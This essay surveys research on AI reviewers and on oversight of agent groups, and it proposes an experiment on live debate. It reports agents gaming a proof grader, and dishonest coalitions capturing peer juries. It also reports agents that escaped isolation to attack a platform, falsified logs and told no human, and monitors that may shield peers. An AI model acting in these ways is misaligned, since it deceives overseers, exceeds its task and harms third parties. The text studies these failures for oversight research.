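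Zhou and colleagues also credit the weighted votes with part of the benefit, but this is hard to reconcile with the weights. An academic expert's vote counts 1.8 and an industry manager's 0.9, with the other four in between. Across all possible splits, the weights overrule a plain majority in only two line-ups, and in both the academic expert and one ally outvote the other three. In all other cases, a comment passes if three of the five voters support it. The chair also uses the weighted scores to set priorities, but some of the reported difference is probably variation between runs.

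None of these comparisons tests whether the comments were correct. A judge can prefer the better-argued of two papers even when both contain the same error.

### Eight models against human reviewers

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight AI models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025, reply to rebuttals, discuss and decide. They compared the models with human records of the same four stages.

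A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as another person's did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

Reviewers who are individually strong can make a weak panel if their errors are correlated. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each reviewer, human or AI, has scoring errors with a variance of 1, and that any two reviewers' errors have correlation $r$. The average of $n$ scores then has an error variance of $r + (1-r)/n$. If $r$ is 0.1 for people, the average of three people's scores has an error variance of 0.40. If $r$ is 0.3 for models, it takes eight models to do about as well, with 0.39. Adding more models can never bring the variance below 0.3, but five people reach 0.28.

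The figure of 2.4 to 3.0 is a number of people, which differs from the number of effective independent voters. The latter compares a panel with ideal reviewers who share no errors. In the example, the eight models match 3.1 people but only 2.6 effective voters, because people's errors overlap too.

The panel also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This is the most generous way to count, because a weakness counted as found if any one of the eight reviews mentioned it.

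Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The shared errors remained after the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

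In a separate test, nine AI models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Newsroom America describes a rejected paper that all nine would have accepted based on its AI reviews, though most of them agreed with the rejection after reading the human reviews. Some of the gap between the two rates would exist even if the AI reviews were just as good, because the conference's chairs had based their decisions on the human reviews.

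The same caution applies to the whole study because it compares the models with recorded human judgements, and human reviewers miss real faults and report false ones. The main measure of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for real faults that only they noticed. In principle, a panel could differ from the human reviewers because it is right more often.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, argue that AI reviews are now better than human ones. In head-to-head comparisons, AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure King and Worthington could construct, even though journal editors and authors had judged the human reviews unusually good. Other comparisons they cite had mixed results. Human reports on 119 articles at *BMJ Open* made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. At a cardiology journal, however,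 two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

These results concern the quality of individual reviews, so a panel of AI reviewers could still be poor. If every AI review is good but has the same gaps, the first is very useful but the eighth adds little. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that AI reviews of submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, similarly agreed too much, and calls this a "hivemind effect". *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with people on 300 submissions to the same conference and found that the models used a narrower range of scores. Their reviews more often criticized a paper for having too few comparisons with existing methods, while human reviews more often brought up the amount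 of computation required.

Using one AI review alongside several human ones avoids most of this problem, because the shared AI errors enter only once. The AAAI-26 conference did this for 22,977 papers, according to King and Worthington. Showing the same AI report to every human reviewer would bring the problem back. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that reviewers who all see one AI assessment can repeat its mistakes and miss what it missed, and that showing it to only one reviewer can be better.

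### Papers with known faults

When experimenters plant an error in a paper, they know what is wrong and can count how often a reviewer finds it, without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Beyond Imitation*, Clanuwat (2026) built a benchmark by inserting logical contradictions into conference papers, and reports high detection rates for a system that works through the manuscript in detail before writing its review.

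In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. About three-quarters of the 800 reviews recommended major revision or rejection, although all the articles had passed human review. The rate ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another, whose verdicts therefore could not help an editor distinguish between articles. When Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws, so severe reviews were evidently not always accurate. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) also found that AI reviewers missed verified errors, and that they described figures they had not been given. Supplying the figures slightly raised the scores and made error detection worse.

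*PaperAnchor* (2026) altered five numbers in the text of each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the overall score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Some of these reviews may have repeated a wrong value without recognising the error. Removing the experiments and every table lowered the score by about 6 points with Claude Opus as the reviewer, 2.5 with the smaller Sonnet and 0 with Haiku, the smallest. An overseer who reads only the scores would miss faults that appear in the written reviews.

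### A second reviewer from another developer

If copies of a model share blind spots, a reviewer from a different developer should find errors that the copies miss. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The errors were false facts, inconsistencies, unhandled cases, missing ways to recover from a failure, and missing functions.

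Claude then reviewed the work in a new session, without the conversation that had produced it. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed it. The reviewers never read one another's reports, so a pair's score is the number of planted errors that at least one of the two found.

| Two reviews of the same work | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
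| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair's 14-point lead over two Claude reviews is unlikely to be chance, but its 4-point lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews could be. The mixed pair may have beaten two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. In the run behind these figures, one GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews together. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a more capable one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model, found 20% of the errors on average, compared with 27% for Claude in a fresh session.

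Some results suggest that the models did notice different things. Two fresh Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either found, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46%. Claude scored higher on code, and all the outside models scored higher on the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance.

Claude reviewed less accurately when it made a second review pass in the conversation where it had written the work, scoring an F1 of 21.7% compared with 28.6% for a fresh Claude review. None of the other eight alternatives tested differed reliably from the fresh review. More rounds of review do not necessarily mean more checking, particularly if the reviewer can see its own earlier conclusions.

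The study has serious limits. Song is its only author and has no raw model output for the Claude reviews, so nobody can verify those records. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The remaining Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them. The program that scored the reviews could credit one for naming the right line without identifying the error. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, while 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score. The best pair of reviewers together missed 65 of the 150 errors.

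*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a larger study of simpler judgements, also found that diversity helps. It had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true. The correlation between two models' errors, measured from their internal activity, was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. By the formula for effective voters, a mixed pair is worth 1.59 independent voters, compared with 1.47 for a same-family pair. Choosing reviewers from different developers is easy and seems worth doing, but most of the correlation remains.

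### A loop that generates, verifies and revises

A review is most useful for oversight if it leads to a corrected answer or to no answer. Google DeepMind built Aletheia, a system for mathematical research, around this idea. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's three parts, which all run on the same Gemini model. A Generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, and a Verifier checks it. If the Verifier finds a fault, a Reviser changes the solution and the Verifier checks it again. The loop ends when the Verifier approves the solution. If the system reaches a preset number of attempts first, it reports failure.

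The developers separated the Verifier because the model could recognise flaws in a finished solution that it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it cannot solve a problem. They also suggest that a long chain of working may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is, so a reader who doesn't see the working is harder to fool. The second explanation would fit the common finding that a model reviews its own work better in a new conversation, although Song's data showed only a small and unreliable difference between a review in a new conversation and a first review in the original one.

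Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and human graders gave these an accuracy of 96%. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and these had an accuracy above 82%. Aletheia did better on both sets than Deep Think, the reasoning system it is built on, even when Deep Think used more computation. These results date from January 2026, and the base models have since improved.

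The second set is the more realistic test of review on hard material. The loop held back more than 40% of its answers, which left fewer for an expert to check, and Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions if they were more reliable. But up to about one in six of the solutions the Verifier approved were still wrong. Some of the answers the loop withheld may have been right, but the reported figures do not show how many.

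The errors that get through are likely to be subtle. Before the model learned to use web search, it cited papers that did not exist. Afterwards it mostly cited real papers, but sometimes for results they do not contain. In one example, it attributed a "classical result" on prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos that does not contain it. A reviewer that checks only whether the paper exists would miss this error.

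Aletheia relies on a model's judgment to decide when to stop. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe this as the usual arrangement in *Autonomous Research Agents*, which examines 24 research systems in detail. Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop without a person. Seven of those repeated a fixed procedure, one had a check that only its developers vouched for, and the only one with an externally validated check predates language-model agents. Where a proof assistant such as Lean can check each step mechanically, the loop has a much more reliable basis for stopping.

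### When a reviewer may overrule the author

Aletheia's Verifier can send work back, but other systems let the reviewer replace an answer with its own, which is risky if the original answer was right. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) measured how much damage such a reviewer does and how much of it a simple rule prevents.

In the main task, a model had to choose one of seven policies. A policy was eligible only if it lay within a set distance of what one protected group wanted, and the best eligible policy was the one with the smallest total distance from everybody's wishes. The reviewer saw the same information and a proposal that was correct, ineligible, or eligible but not the best. It wrote a structured report with its recommendation and the relevant numbers.

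Ali then applied two rules to the same report. *Broad override* always replaced the proposal with the reviewer's recommendation. The *evidence gate* did so only if the report correctly showed that the proposal broke the protected condition and that the replacement met it. A program checked the numbers against the task data.

With broad override, the reviewers spoiled 85 of 96 correct proposals with each of the two models tested, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The gate spoiled none by design, since a correct proposal breaks no condition. It also replaced violating proposals with the best available policy as often as broad override did. The gate could never improve a proposal that was acceptable but not the best. This mattered little here, because reviewers with broad override found the best policy in only 2 of 96 such cases with one model and 6 of 96 with the other.

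In a second task, choosing a set of public projects within a budget, the reviewers were much better at improving acceptable proposals. For Qwen, the gate gained 59.4 percentage points on correct proposals and lost 51.0 on acceptable ones. If $p$ is the share of correct proposals among those that break no condition, the gate gives more best answers when

$$59.4\,p > 51.0\,(1-p), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > 46\%.$$

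The threshold was 68% for Mistral but only 2% and 7% in the policy task. A reviewer's authority should therefore depend on how good the author already is, as well as on the reviewer.

The first version of the experiment always asked for a recommendation, which may have pushed the reviewers to make changes. Ali therefore gave them an explicit choice to retain the proposal, replace it or escalate the case. With this choice, Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the condition. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, even with the option to retain them. Neither model escalated any cases.

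When the models wrote their own proposals for the policy task, Qwen's reviewer under broad override fixed 2 wrong answers but made 7 of the 8 right ones wrong. With the gate, it fixed 1 wrong answer and ruined no right ones. Both models are small and solved few of these tasks unaided, so a stronger reviewer would presumably ruin fewer right answers.

Hao and colleagues had only asked agents to name a concrete fault before switching positions, whereas Ali's rule requires a program to confirm the fault before anything changes. The program could do this easily because every condition was arithmetic on data it already held. For a research paper, a program could confirm an objection to a wrong number by recomputing a total or running the code. It could not confirm that an experiment needed a different control group, so a rule as strict as Ali's would keep the author's version even if the reviewer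 was right.

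## Observations of large groups of agents

Ali's evidence gate stopped reviewers from acting on bad objections. In a large group, however, agents can raise good objections that nobody acts on, as happened in a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment. A later DeepMind study tested what changes when agents can enforce their objections.

### False proofs in a shared library

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at DeepMind gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean. The conjectures ranged from simple problems to unsolved ones. According to the technology site tbreak, the researchers posted the results on September 3, 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that they wanted to see how a large group collaborates and had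 not planned to test for cheating.

The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library. Whenever an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library and closed the problem to the other agents. The prompt included a ban on cheating and a warning that the system would detect it and give no credit. Agents could also send bug reports and grievances through a feedback tool. They took this to be a way to contact the organisers, but nobody monitored it during the run.

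In the first 57 minutes, the group correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent, prover-theta, found a flaw in the grading that let false proofs pass. Other agents found these proofs while searching the library for useful techniques, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems, about twice its earlier pace, though these problems were presumably harder. Clark (2026) quotes the paper's breakdown of the agents in *Import AI 472*.

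| Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|
| 62% | Never noticed the flaw and kept working on real proofs |
| 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| 9% | Used the flaw despite the prompt |
| 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |

The agents that changed their minds had learned from their peers' success that the rule was not enforced, though they had not come to believe the false proofs. One reasoned that the warning in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up on honest work after cheating peers repeatedly claimed the problems they were trying to prove. These agents behaved worse because the messages and proofs they read gave them accurate information about the rules.

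### Objections that nobody enforced

Among the objectors, Prover-beta audited the library, told three peers privately that the accepted proofs contained no mathematics, demanded disqualifications and stopped working in protest. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw with its own test, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board, filed a bug report and left the simulation. Prover-phi guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to test the agents' alignment, and demanded that the organisers reopen the problems and take credit away from the agents that had cheated. Several agents proposed fixes to the grader.

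Clark notes that none of the objecting agents had the tools to stop the cheating. But they outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14, so a vote among the agents that knew about the flaw would probably have rejected the false proofs. Their disagreement was also visible on the public board and in the feedback tool, whereas an overseer had no remaining disagreement to notice in the small debates where agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. Someone reading either the board or the feedback during the run could have paused it, although a person who checked once an hour might have found no problems left.

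Detection was also easier than usual, because an agent that suspected a Lean proof could examine the file and run it. The share of agents that objected is therefore a poor guide to how many would notice a subtle error in ordinary work.

The Next Web reports that Paglieri and colleagues argue that fixing the grader would not have been enough, because cheats are faster and more persistent than the organisers repairing verification. They draw instead on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. They treat the library as a shared resource whose users need rules they can help to make and penalties that increase with the offence.

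The paper also observes that the channels that spread the false proofs made the audits possible. The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. The claim about cheating seems too strong. Prover-theta could have found the flaw alone, but the others mostly learned of it from the library, so isolated agents would probably have cheated less, though they would also have objected less.

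A case study like this can show that a behaviour is possible. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a chance result unlikely. But the percentages in the table are less reliable than a sample of 100 suggests, because the agents were reacting to one another. By the formula for effective independent voters, a correlation of only 0.1 between their choices would make 100 agents equivalent to about nine independent observations.

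The case study provides even weaker evidence about causes. The agents that converted mentioned the empty threat, the closing of problems and how easily others cheated, but all three were present in the same run, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The agents' written reasons may not resolve this either, since Batra and colleagues found that agents in debates often settle on an answer before writing any explanation.

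### Juries that can retract a proof

DeepMind's *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on December 4, 2026, tested enforcement directly. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the study again had 100 agents and 71 conjectures in Lean, but most of the agents ran newer models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. In some, juries of agents could review work and impose sanctions.

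When the agents had these powers, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender, without sanctioning any honest agent. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. Without the powers, between 44% and 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. The September run had ended at about the same level (34 of 71 problems, or 48%), so newer models alone evidently did not stop the fraud.

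Because the researchers varied the rules, this study provides much better evidence about causes than the September one. Agents in both settings could detect fraud, but they corrected the library only when a verdict had consequences. However, 200 simulations over 37 conditions average only five or six per condition. A jury design that failed in one run out of three would still pass five runs in a row about 13% of the time, so the perfect record is better evidence for enforcement in general than for any particular design.

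Retracting a false proof corrects the record but leaves the conjecture unproven. A jury that is good at rejecting bad work may not help find a valid proof.

In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) gives three reasons why rules that work for human communities may fail among AI agents. Agents often keep no memory between sessions, so the threat of punishment may not deter them. Copies of one model lack the independence that makes a crowd's judgement valuable, and a tendency to please others can turn deliberation into empty agreement. Retraction and expulsion don't depend on the offender's memory, because they remove the bad work and the offender. The other two problems affect jurors, but probably do less damage when a juror can check a proof by running it.

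Agents are not always so willing to expel their peers. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had agents share a simulated fishery and write their own laws as short programs, then test and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, a self-governing community had a 75.0% chance of surviving with nobody starving, compared with 52.5% without self-government. When there were too few fish for everyone, agents readily drafted laws to remove some members but often voted those laws down, and the fishery collapsed.

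The vote depended heavily on how the law was presented. The same exile law passed 8% of the time when a preview immediately named the agent it would remove, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. The results do not contradict DeepMind's, since the agents in the fishery faced exile because there were too many to feed, while the ones facing the juries had cheated. But Rehm also found that one sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents removed themselves from 2.5% to 91%. A sanctioning rate from one simulation could be just as sensitive to wording that was not varied.

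The choice of model can matter as much. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated town, built by the company Emergence AI, where the same starting point led to anything from stable self-government to the death of every agent, depending on which model ran them. A simulation can show that a rule made a difference for certain models under certain prompts. Testing whether the rule would work for other agents requires another simulation, preferably with a different model.

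### How a bloc takes over a jury

EconoTimes reports that when a dishonest coalition made up around half of the group, it could take over DeepMind's peer juries and use them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted this better.

A calculation shows why half is the danger point. Suppose a jury is drawn at random from a large group and decides by majority, and all the dishonest agents vote together. The chance that they control the jury is as follows.

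| Dishonest share of the group | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

A larger jury is more likely to side with the majority of the group it is drawn from, so it protects an honest majority but also entrenches a dishonest one. Expulsion makes this worse. If 50 agents are honest and 50 are not, wrongly expelling one honest agent leaves the others outnumbered, and the next jury is slightly more likely to expel another. A few early verdicts could therefore decide which side gains control of a nearly evenly split group.

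The risk of a dishonest jury depends on the share of cheaters among the agents that serve on it. In the September run, 14% of all agents cheated, but they made up 37% of those that knew about the flaw. A random jury of five from the whole group would have had a dishonest majority about 2% of the time. If only agents that knew about the flaw had volunteered, the chance would have been about 25%. Calling jurors at random, including agents that have paid no attention to the dispute, is safer in this respect, as long as the jurors then examine the evidence.

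Independent juries presumably hold up better because a bloc cannot gain seats on them by growing. But somebody trustworthy still has to choose the jurors or the police, and a jury from outside the group could share the group's errors if it runs on the same model.

### Agents that knew and told no human

A real incident in July 2026 went very differently from the September experiment. OpenAI was running agents that were meant to be isolated from one another in a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents had written. Two of the investigators were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood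 Research, an AI safety group.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but very few held back. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, so it should continue. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the group, and none did.

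The DeepMind agents had a feedback tool, and most of those that noticed the cheating objected. The OpenAI agents had no obvious way to reach a person, and some gave this as their reason for staying silent, though they did not look for one. The models and tasks also differed, so this comparison does not establish that the reporting channel made the difference. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so the sample would include few agents that stayed away from it. Providing a reporting channel is still an easy precaution, as long as somebody reads the reports.

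Some objections within the group did have an effect. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The veto worked because the first agent had agreed to wait for an answer. In another case, an agent invited vetoes of its plan but waited only about 40 seconds, and went ahead when none arrived. Live exchange can therefore stop an action if other agents have time to object, but in this incident it stopped an email and did not stop the wider attack.

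### AI readers of agent logs

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not read all the transcripts themselves, as many ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search and summarise them, which cost roughly $400,000 in computation. Because the runs were already over, this review could not have stopped the attack. It was also one-way, since OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and the investigators could not question it.

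METR acknowledges that the readers were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The sweep for agents that considered alerting people returned ten cases, of which between four and seven were false. The readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to check because both the analysis and the original messages were difficult to interpret.

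The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description, and the reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second reader, running on the same model, review the case. It suggested that the first reader might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The second review made the account worse, much as correlated reviewers repeat one another's errors on research papers.

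Deception was also a concern because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports on research led by Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, who warns that an AI monitor may fail to flag problems to protect a peer. Some critics think the experiment's design may explain its results. A quarter of DeepMind's agents did report their peers, so models do not always protect one another.

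The logs were not fully trustworthy. Agents had falsified records in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, apparently as small tests. The AI search that found these cases missed several others that the investigators knew about.

Reading each transcript separately can also miss properties of the group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, including being easy to monitor. A message asking another agent to run a test may look harmless to someone who doesn't know what the group intends to do with the result. METR had to trace messages from the agents that wrote them to those that read them in order to reconstruct what had happened. The investigators believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the readers' mistakes, but they say the investigation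 would have been impossible in six days without AI.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how well AI models audit transcripts that people had already labelled. They tested older and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false positive rate, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. Two other strong models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task when given the researchers' prompt.

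These rates are good, but their usefulness depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose 1% of 1,300 transcripts contain sandbagging. A reader with these error rates would catch about 10 of the 13 cases and raise about 64 false alarms, so only one flag in seven would be genuine. If half the transcripts contained sandbagging, 94% of the flags would be genuine.

Hall and Thompson conclude that such readers are much better suited to estimating how often something happens than to catching every case. If $p$ is the true share of transcripts with sandbagging and $f$ is the share that the reader flags, then

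$$f = 0.80\,p + 0.05\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{f-0.05}{0.75}.$$

If the reader flags 20% of transcripts, the true share is about 20%, but if it flags 8%, the true share is only 4%. The correction works without anyone knowing which flags are right. But it assumes the error rates are the same on the new transcripts as on the labelled ones, which is doubtful for transcripts as long as those from the Hugging Face attack, some of which the agents had altered.

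## How to test live oversight experimentally

Debating agents can read what a peer wrote and answer it, and either ability might give them an advantage over agents that work alone. Comparing the two groups does not show how much each ability contributes. If all of the benefit comes from reading, an overseer could collect separate reports instead, which need fewer resources and stay independent of one another. The experiment proposed here measures the two benefits separately. None of the studies described so far has done this, though several have built parts of the design.

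Research on people gives some reason to think replying matters. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) cites a 1989 study by Schober and Clark as evidence that participants in a conversation understand it differently from overhearers. Participants work out a shared understanding as they talk, while overhearers get only the result. A language model receives the same input from a live message as from a forged one with the same wording, so any similar effect in models would have to come from later messages that fit what the model wrote.

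### The task

Each item is a worked solution of about ten steps, such as a proof, a calculation or a short program. Half of the solutions contain one error at a known step, and the rest are sound. An agent decides whether the solution is sound and, if it isn't, names the first faulty step.

A program can score these verdicts without an AI judge, whose labels may depend on the model used. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) used two models to label the stance of simulated social media posts. The two models agreed on only 43.6% of the labels and disagreed about the direction of the treatment's effect.

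The errors have to be hard to spot. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet think up plausible mistakes for grade-school word problems, draft at least three wrong solutions, and refine the best one. They asked for conceptual mistakes because a debater with a calculator would expose arithmetic errors. They also asked the model to remove differences in style that might give the wrong solution away.

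Errors that a model plants on request may differ from errors it makes unintentionally, so about half of the faulty solutions should be models' own failed attempts at problems with known answers. A person should mark the first faulty step in each of these attempts.

### Six conditions

For each item, six copies of a model write an opening verdict with reasons, and a program splits them at random into two groups of three. All six conditions start from these saved verdicts, so no condition gains an advantage from a better start. Except in the first condition, each agent then revises three times, and the group's answer is the majority verdict.

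| Condition | What an agent reads before revising | What the step from the previous condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One answer | Nothing, because a single opening verdict stands | |
| 2. Self-reflection | Its own earlier messages | Further attempts, and a vote among three |
| 3. Claimed agreement | The same, plus the verdicts of two peers without reasons | Knowing what peers concluded |
| 4. Replay | The same, plus those peers' full messages, recorded from the other group's live exchange | The content of the messages |
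| 5. Live exchange | Its own messages and those of its own group | The ability to respond |
| 6. Live exchange with a defender | The same as in live exchange, but one member has instructions to defend an error | The harm that a persistent wrong peer can do |

Suppose that groups catch 50% of the errors with one answer, 56% with self-reflection, 57% with claimed agreement, 60% with replay and 63% with live exchange. The usual experiment would show only that debate beats self-reflection by 7 points. Adding the claimed-agreement and replay conditions would let researchers attribute 1 of those points to the peers' verdicts, 3 to their reasons and 3 to the ability to respond.

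The claims in the third condition are only the verdicts from the recorded messages. Across both groups, they are right exactly as often as the live peers, and they change from round to round as the recorded peers' verdicts did. The request to revise should have the same wording in every condition, because Hao and colleagues found that a small change in wording nearly doubled how often GPT-4o changed its answer.

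Replay also adds a lot of text, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found that extra text can lower accuracy even when it is irrelevant. The experimenters should therefore run an extra version of the third condition on a random fifth of the items, padding the claims with solutions to other problems until they are as long as the recorded messages.

Agents that reflect alone should also get as many tokens as the live group. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents working alone as many calls to the model as interacting agents had. That equalises the number of attempts but not the amount of text, since agents with peers read much more. It is better to equalise tokens by adding members to the reflecting group. If a live group uses 9,000 tokens per item and an agent reflecting alone uses 1,800, five agents can reflect with the same number of tokens.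 The live group can then be compared with the first three agents at equal numbers of rounds, and with all five at equal numbers of tokens.

### How the replay condition works

In the replay condition, an agent from one group reads what two members of the other group wrote about the same item, one round at a time. It writes its own messages as usual, but nobody reads them. Every recorded message also had live readers in its own group, so across both groups the live and replay conditions use the same messages. The conditions differ in whether a message was written to the agent that reads it.

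The experiment needs at least two rounds because live exchange and replay are identical in the first, when the agent reads two opening verdicts by peers who had not seen its own. By the second round, live peers have read the agent's opening verdict and can comment on it, while recorded peers comment on someone else's. Three rounds are better, because an objection the agent writes in round 1 reaches its peers in round 2, and their answer reaches the agent in round 3.

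The first round also serves as a null test, since a gap there too large to be chance would mean a fault in the setup. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model, and pairs it with positive controls, which are conditions with a known effect. A positive control here could be a live peer that has the answer key and explains the faulty step. If even that peer doesn't help the group catch more errors, the experiment is too insensitive to support conclusions about ordinary peers.

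The recording has to come from a different group. If an agent reread the messages from its own exchange, with the model set to give repeatable output, it would write the same replies as before, and the recorded answers would fit them perfectly. Live exchange and replay would give equal results by construction. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) uses exact replay to confirm that the software can reproduce a discussion before the experimenters change anything. That check would be worth running here too.

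Not every model gives repeatable outputs, however. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) replayed social-deduction games from saved points with one player's language rewritten. The model could answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, so the experimenters also ran replays without rewriting to measure this variation.

The main weakness of replay is that recorded messages may not match what the agent has said. A recorded peer might write "you are wrong about step 4" to an agent that never mentioned step 4, and the confusion could lower the agent's accuracy. Live exchange would then look better even if the ability to respond did not help. To test for this, a second version of replay can present the whole recorded discussion as a conversation among three other agents, so that every remark makes sense but none is addressed to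 the agent reading it. If live exchange beats both versions, the ability to respond probably helps. If it beats only the first, the mismatched messages are the more likely cause.

The closest precedent comes from game theory. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested pairs of small models on ten-round games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players switched moves between rounds 18.9% of the time when they could send each other a sentence before each move, and 63.8% of the time when they could not. The researchers then took recorded games, kept the history fixed, and either replaced the latest message with irrelevant text or attributed it to the other player. They note that this test can miss effects on the whole system, because a changed move would have altered everything that followed. In a separate experiment, they altered the models'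 internal activity and let the games continue. They did not compare a live partner with a recording of one, and their games had no errors to catch.

### A member that defends an error

In the sixth condition, one member of each group gets the answer key and a private instruction. This member has to argue that the faulty step is sound or, if the solution has no error, that a particular step is wrong. Unlike a scripted peer, this member can answer objections, so live exchange could help it as much as it helps the honest members.

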